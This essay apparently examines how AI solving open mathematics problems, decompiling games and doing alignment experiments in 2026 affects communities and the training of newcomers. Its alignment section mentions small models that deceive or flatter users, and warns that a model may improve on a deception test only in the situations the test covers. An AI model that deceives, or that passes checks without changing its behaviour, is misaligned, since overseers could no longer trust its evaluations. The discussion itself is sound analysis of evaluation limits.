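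Dana Moshkovitz had a more personal loss in October. She has worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has known her. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and OpenAI's release included a proof of it with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impressions of the paper, which she found "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. But she could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

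### Are open problems a shared resource?

Two days after the release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting mathematicians' reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In it, Henry Wilton argues that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton accuses OpenAI of washing these structures away for financial gain before anyone could prepare. Wilton also complains that the company hasn't disclosed its failure rate, although the figure of about 4,000 problems gives a rough estimate.

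Henry Bradford worries most about the next generation. Mathematicians need years of effort before they can contribute anything new, and Bradford fears that bright young people may no longer have a reason to make that effort. Bradford wants the community to agree on a realistic way for young scholars to become established. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) also expect graduate students to suffer most. These fears date from the first few days, and nobody has yet measured whether fewer students are choosing mathematics.

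Aaronson argues for welcoming the results. He thinks mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, including a company that mathematicians dislike. Asking companies to hold back would protect mathematicians' careers, but he sees no argument that it would benefit the public. It also couldn't work for long, because anyone with a subscription will soon have similar models. He expects that once people understand the new ideas, they will find many uses for them, some practical. However, an advisory group of leading mathematicians asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined.

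Aaronson has the better argument about who may solve a problem. But a company entitled to solve a problem can still make it harder for others to train by doing so, and he suggests no other way for them to train. Mathematicians can partly replenish the open problems that Wilton treats as a resource by asking new questions, as the Kourovka Notebook's contributors still do, but new questions aren't good substitutes for old ones. The Unique Games Conjecture was respected partly because able people had spent years on it without success. If a model answers a new question in three hours, nobody learns how hard it would have been for a person.

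Other reactions in the collection are more hopeful about what mathematicians could do instead. Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also decide what the good conjectures should be, but is sad that problem-solving is losing its importance. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. He warns against retreating to whatever work still looks uniquely human, and wants a much broader idea of what a mathematician does.

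### Less reason to think aloud

AI may also discourage people from sharing unfinished work, which open collaborations depend on. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished, Tao warned that a rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort before the original researchers have finished. He thought people might stop sharing promising directions as a result.

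Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that some colleagues have told him they will stop posting papers online before publication. He also reports that trainees are rushing papers out because they fear someone else will carry out a strategy they have already described. He has started telling his own students to be more careful about sharing work in progress. He suspects mathematicians could share ideas safely in the past because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much effort.

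These are one mathematician's observations over a few weeks. They matter because Timothy Gowers designed Polymath around half-formed ideas, and because beginners need to show people unfinished work to get corrections. A professor with a permanent job can withstand losing a result to somebody's AI agents, but the same loss could decide whether a student without a publication stays in research.

### The end of decomp.dev

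Volunteers who rebuild the source code of old video games have already lost one of their meeting places. They start from the program that a publisher sold and write code that produces the same program, which used to take teams of hobbyists years. By October 2026 people were doing it with AI, and on 15 October the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports the site's explanation that AI had broken the community side of the work.

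*Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), a TechSpot article, explains that decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can compare the rebuilt program with the original, so an agent can keep trying until they match. The Busy Beaver Challenge and the Equational Theories Project could also check work by computer, which was one of the main reasons they could accept contributions from strangers. Automatic checking therefore helps outsiders take part only while people are better than AI at the task, and it makes them easy to replace once AI catches up.

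The Busy Beaver group reacted differently from decomp.dev. It has carried on even though AI systems now produce many of its new solutions, perhaps because some of its remaining machines are still too hard for anyone. The game volunteers, by contrast, had a goal that AI could finish.

### Getting answers and training people

People have used problem lists to get answers and to train researchers. Until recently, solving a problem did both, because people had to learn a good deal before they could produce an answer. Now they can use AI to produce one without learning as much. Liam Price's AI solutions, which he can't verify himself, are as useful to a reader of Bloom's list as anyone else's, but they don't show that he has learned to do research.

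Invented figures can show the effect on the formula for researchers added. Suppose 200 people try a problem in each case.

Without AI: 200 × 10% who produce something × 30% who stay = 6

With AI: 200 × 40% who produce something × 5% who stay = 4

The second list has 80 people with results instead of 20, and its editor would probably call it a great success, but it leaves the field with two fewer researchers. AI could also increase the number of researchers. Van Doorn now gets further with each problem, still enjoys the work and has more collaborators than before. If most newcomers used AI as he does, both shares would rise. Nobody has measured either share since the models improved, and neither can be measured from a site that records only solved problems.

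People are starting to build problem lists for AI agents to work on. Left to Solve collects 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean, and invites visitors to point an AI agent at one. Solutions count only if they pass a proof checker. The site once showed 75 agents working on 71 problems. It also keeps a public "graveyard" of failed attempts and the reasons they failed, which most lists for humans have never had. People can contribute by copying a single line of text to their agent, without learning any mathematics.

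Colbrook (2026) says the organisers of AIM, a list of problems in applied mathematics, want the community to choose its own questions and learn from the answers, with or without AI, rather than use the list to test models. A companion site publishes papers and videos that explain the solutions. The organisers are also running a competition for the best explanations, with one section for people who haven't finished a first degree and another for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Entries close on 1 January 2027. The prizes reward accuracy and clarity rather than being first, so entrants are at no disadvantage if AI has already solved the problem.

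Explaining a proof is a promising exercise because it requires understanding, and there are now hundreds of important proofs that few people understand. But AI can also write explanations, so a judge may not be able to tell whether entrants understand what they submitted. A short conversation with each entrant would test this better than a polished video.

Seven mathematicians started another project, a forum called MathHelm, after finding OpenAI's October papers too intimidating to assess alone. MathHelm (2026) invites small contributions, such as a question about a proof, an explanation of one step or a missing reference. A student could make these contributions, and experts on the forum could read them. But the forum asks researchers to register under their real names, while the Busy Beaver organisers believed anonymity put newcomers at ease. MathHelm's founders say they often hesitated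 to comment until they felt sure, and a student would presumably hesitate more.

It is still unsettled who should get credit for this work. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a site where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results. He asks who contributed what when one person chooses a problem and guides a model to a proof. The answer matters most to newcomers, who need something to show an employer. A student could learn a great deal from a year of checking other people's AI-generated papers and still have no publication.

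Formalisation, which gave beginners at the Xena Project useful work, is also changing fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, nearly seven times the size of mathlib in 2025. Anthropic announced the result in early September, and by 9 November its agents could do the same work in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, now expects new research to be formalised as people produce it.

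A student can still learn Lean by formalising a theorem that an AI agent has already formalised, just as students prove theorems from textbooks. But they can't expect anyone to need the result, whereas Buzzard's students Kenny Lau and Chris Hughes were adding to a library that other mathematicians used.

### Which alignment projects are left for beginners?

Alignment research is moving in the same direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

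A beginner's first project is often a smaller version of this, such as making a small model less sycophantic and reporting the new score. That project has lost most of its value as a contribution to the field. The same is probably true of trying a known method on several more models, and of many of the easier problems on Neel Nanda's list, which involve small models and have clear right answers. Repeating published experiments has suited volunteers because the instructions already exist, but agents can follow them too.

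The word "well-characterized" in the title is important, though, because someone had decided which behaviour counted as a failure and how to measure it before the agents started. Agents that are good at lowering a score can't settle whether it is the right score. A model that does better on a test of deception may have become more honest, or it may only have stopped deceiving people in the situations the test covers.

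Newcomers could take a model that an agent has supposedly improved, write questions unlike those in the original test, and see whether the improvement holds. This needs only a small open model and some imagination, and a negative result would be useful. Mathematics has similar work. When Leech and colleagues wrote, people still had to confirm that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Reading a definition carefully is easier than proving a theorem, but it takes training to notice what is wrong with a definition.

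Choosing questions is harder for a beginner. AI models did poorly at this in the TASTE study, so the field still needs people who can do it. But experts develop their judgement largely by doing research. If AI takes over the projects people used to learn from, the field could have plenty of AI agents and too few people able to direct them.

Directing agents might become a way to learn. Someone who once spent a month writing code for a single experiment could now run twenty in that time, and would find out much sooner which ideas were bad. They learn from this only if they predict the results beforehand and investigate any surprises. Price and van Doorn had similar tools, but van Doorn has probably learned more mathematics from them than Price has, because he rewrites each proof until he understands it.

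Organisers could also divide a single list into problems that need answers, open to anyone, including people with agents, and problems for practice. Nanda's easier problems were always closer to practice. Stephen Casper's challenges suggest a good format, because he knew the secret rules and could tell entrants whether they were right without judging how important their work was. AI agents could probably produce hundreds of such puzzles cheaply, with the answers hidden. Other agents would solve many of them, but a beginner who wanted to learn would have little reason to use one.
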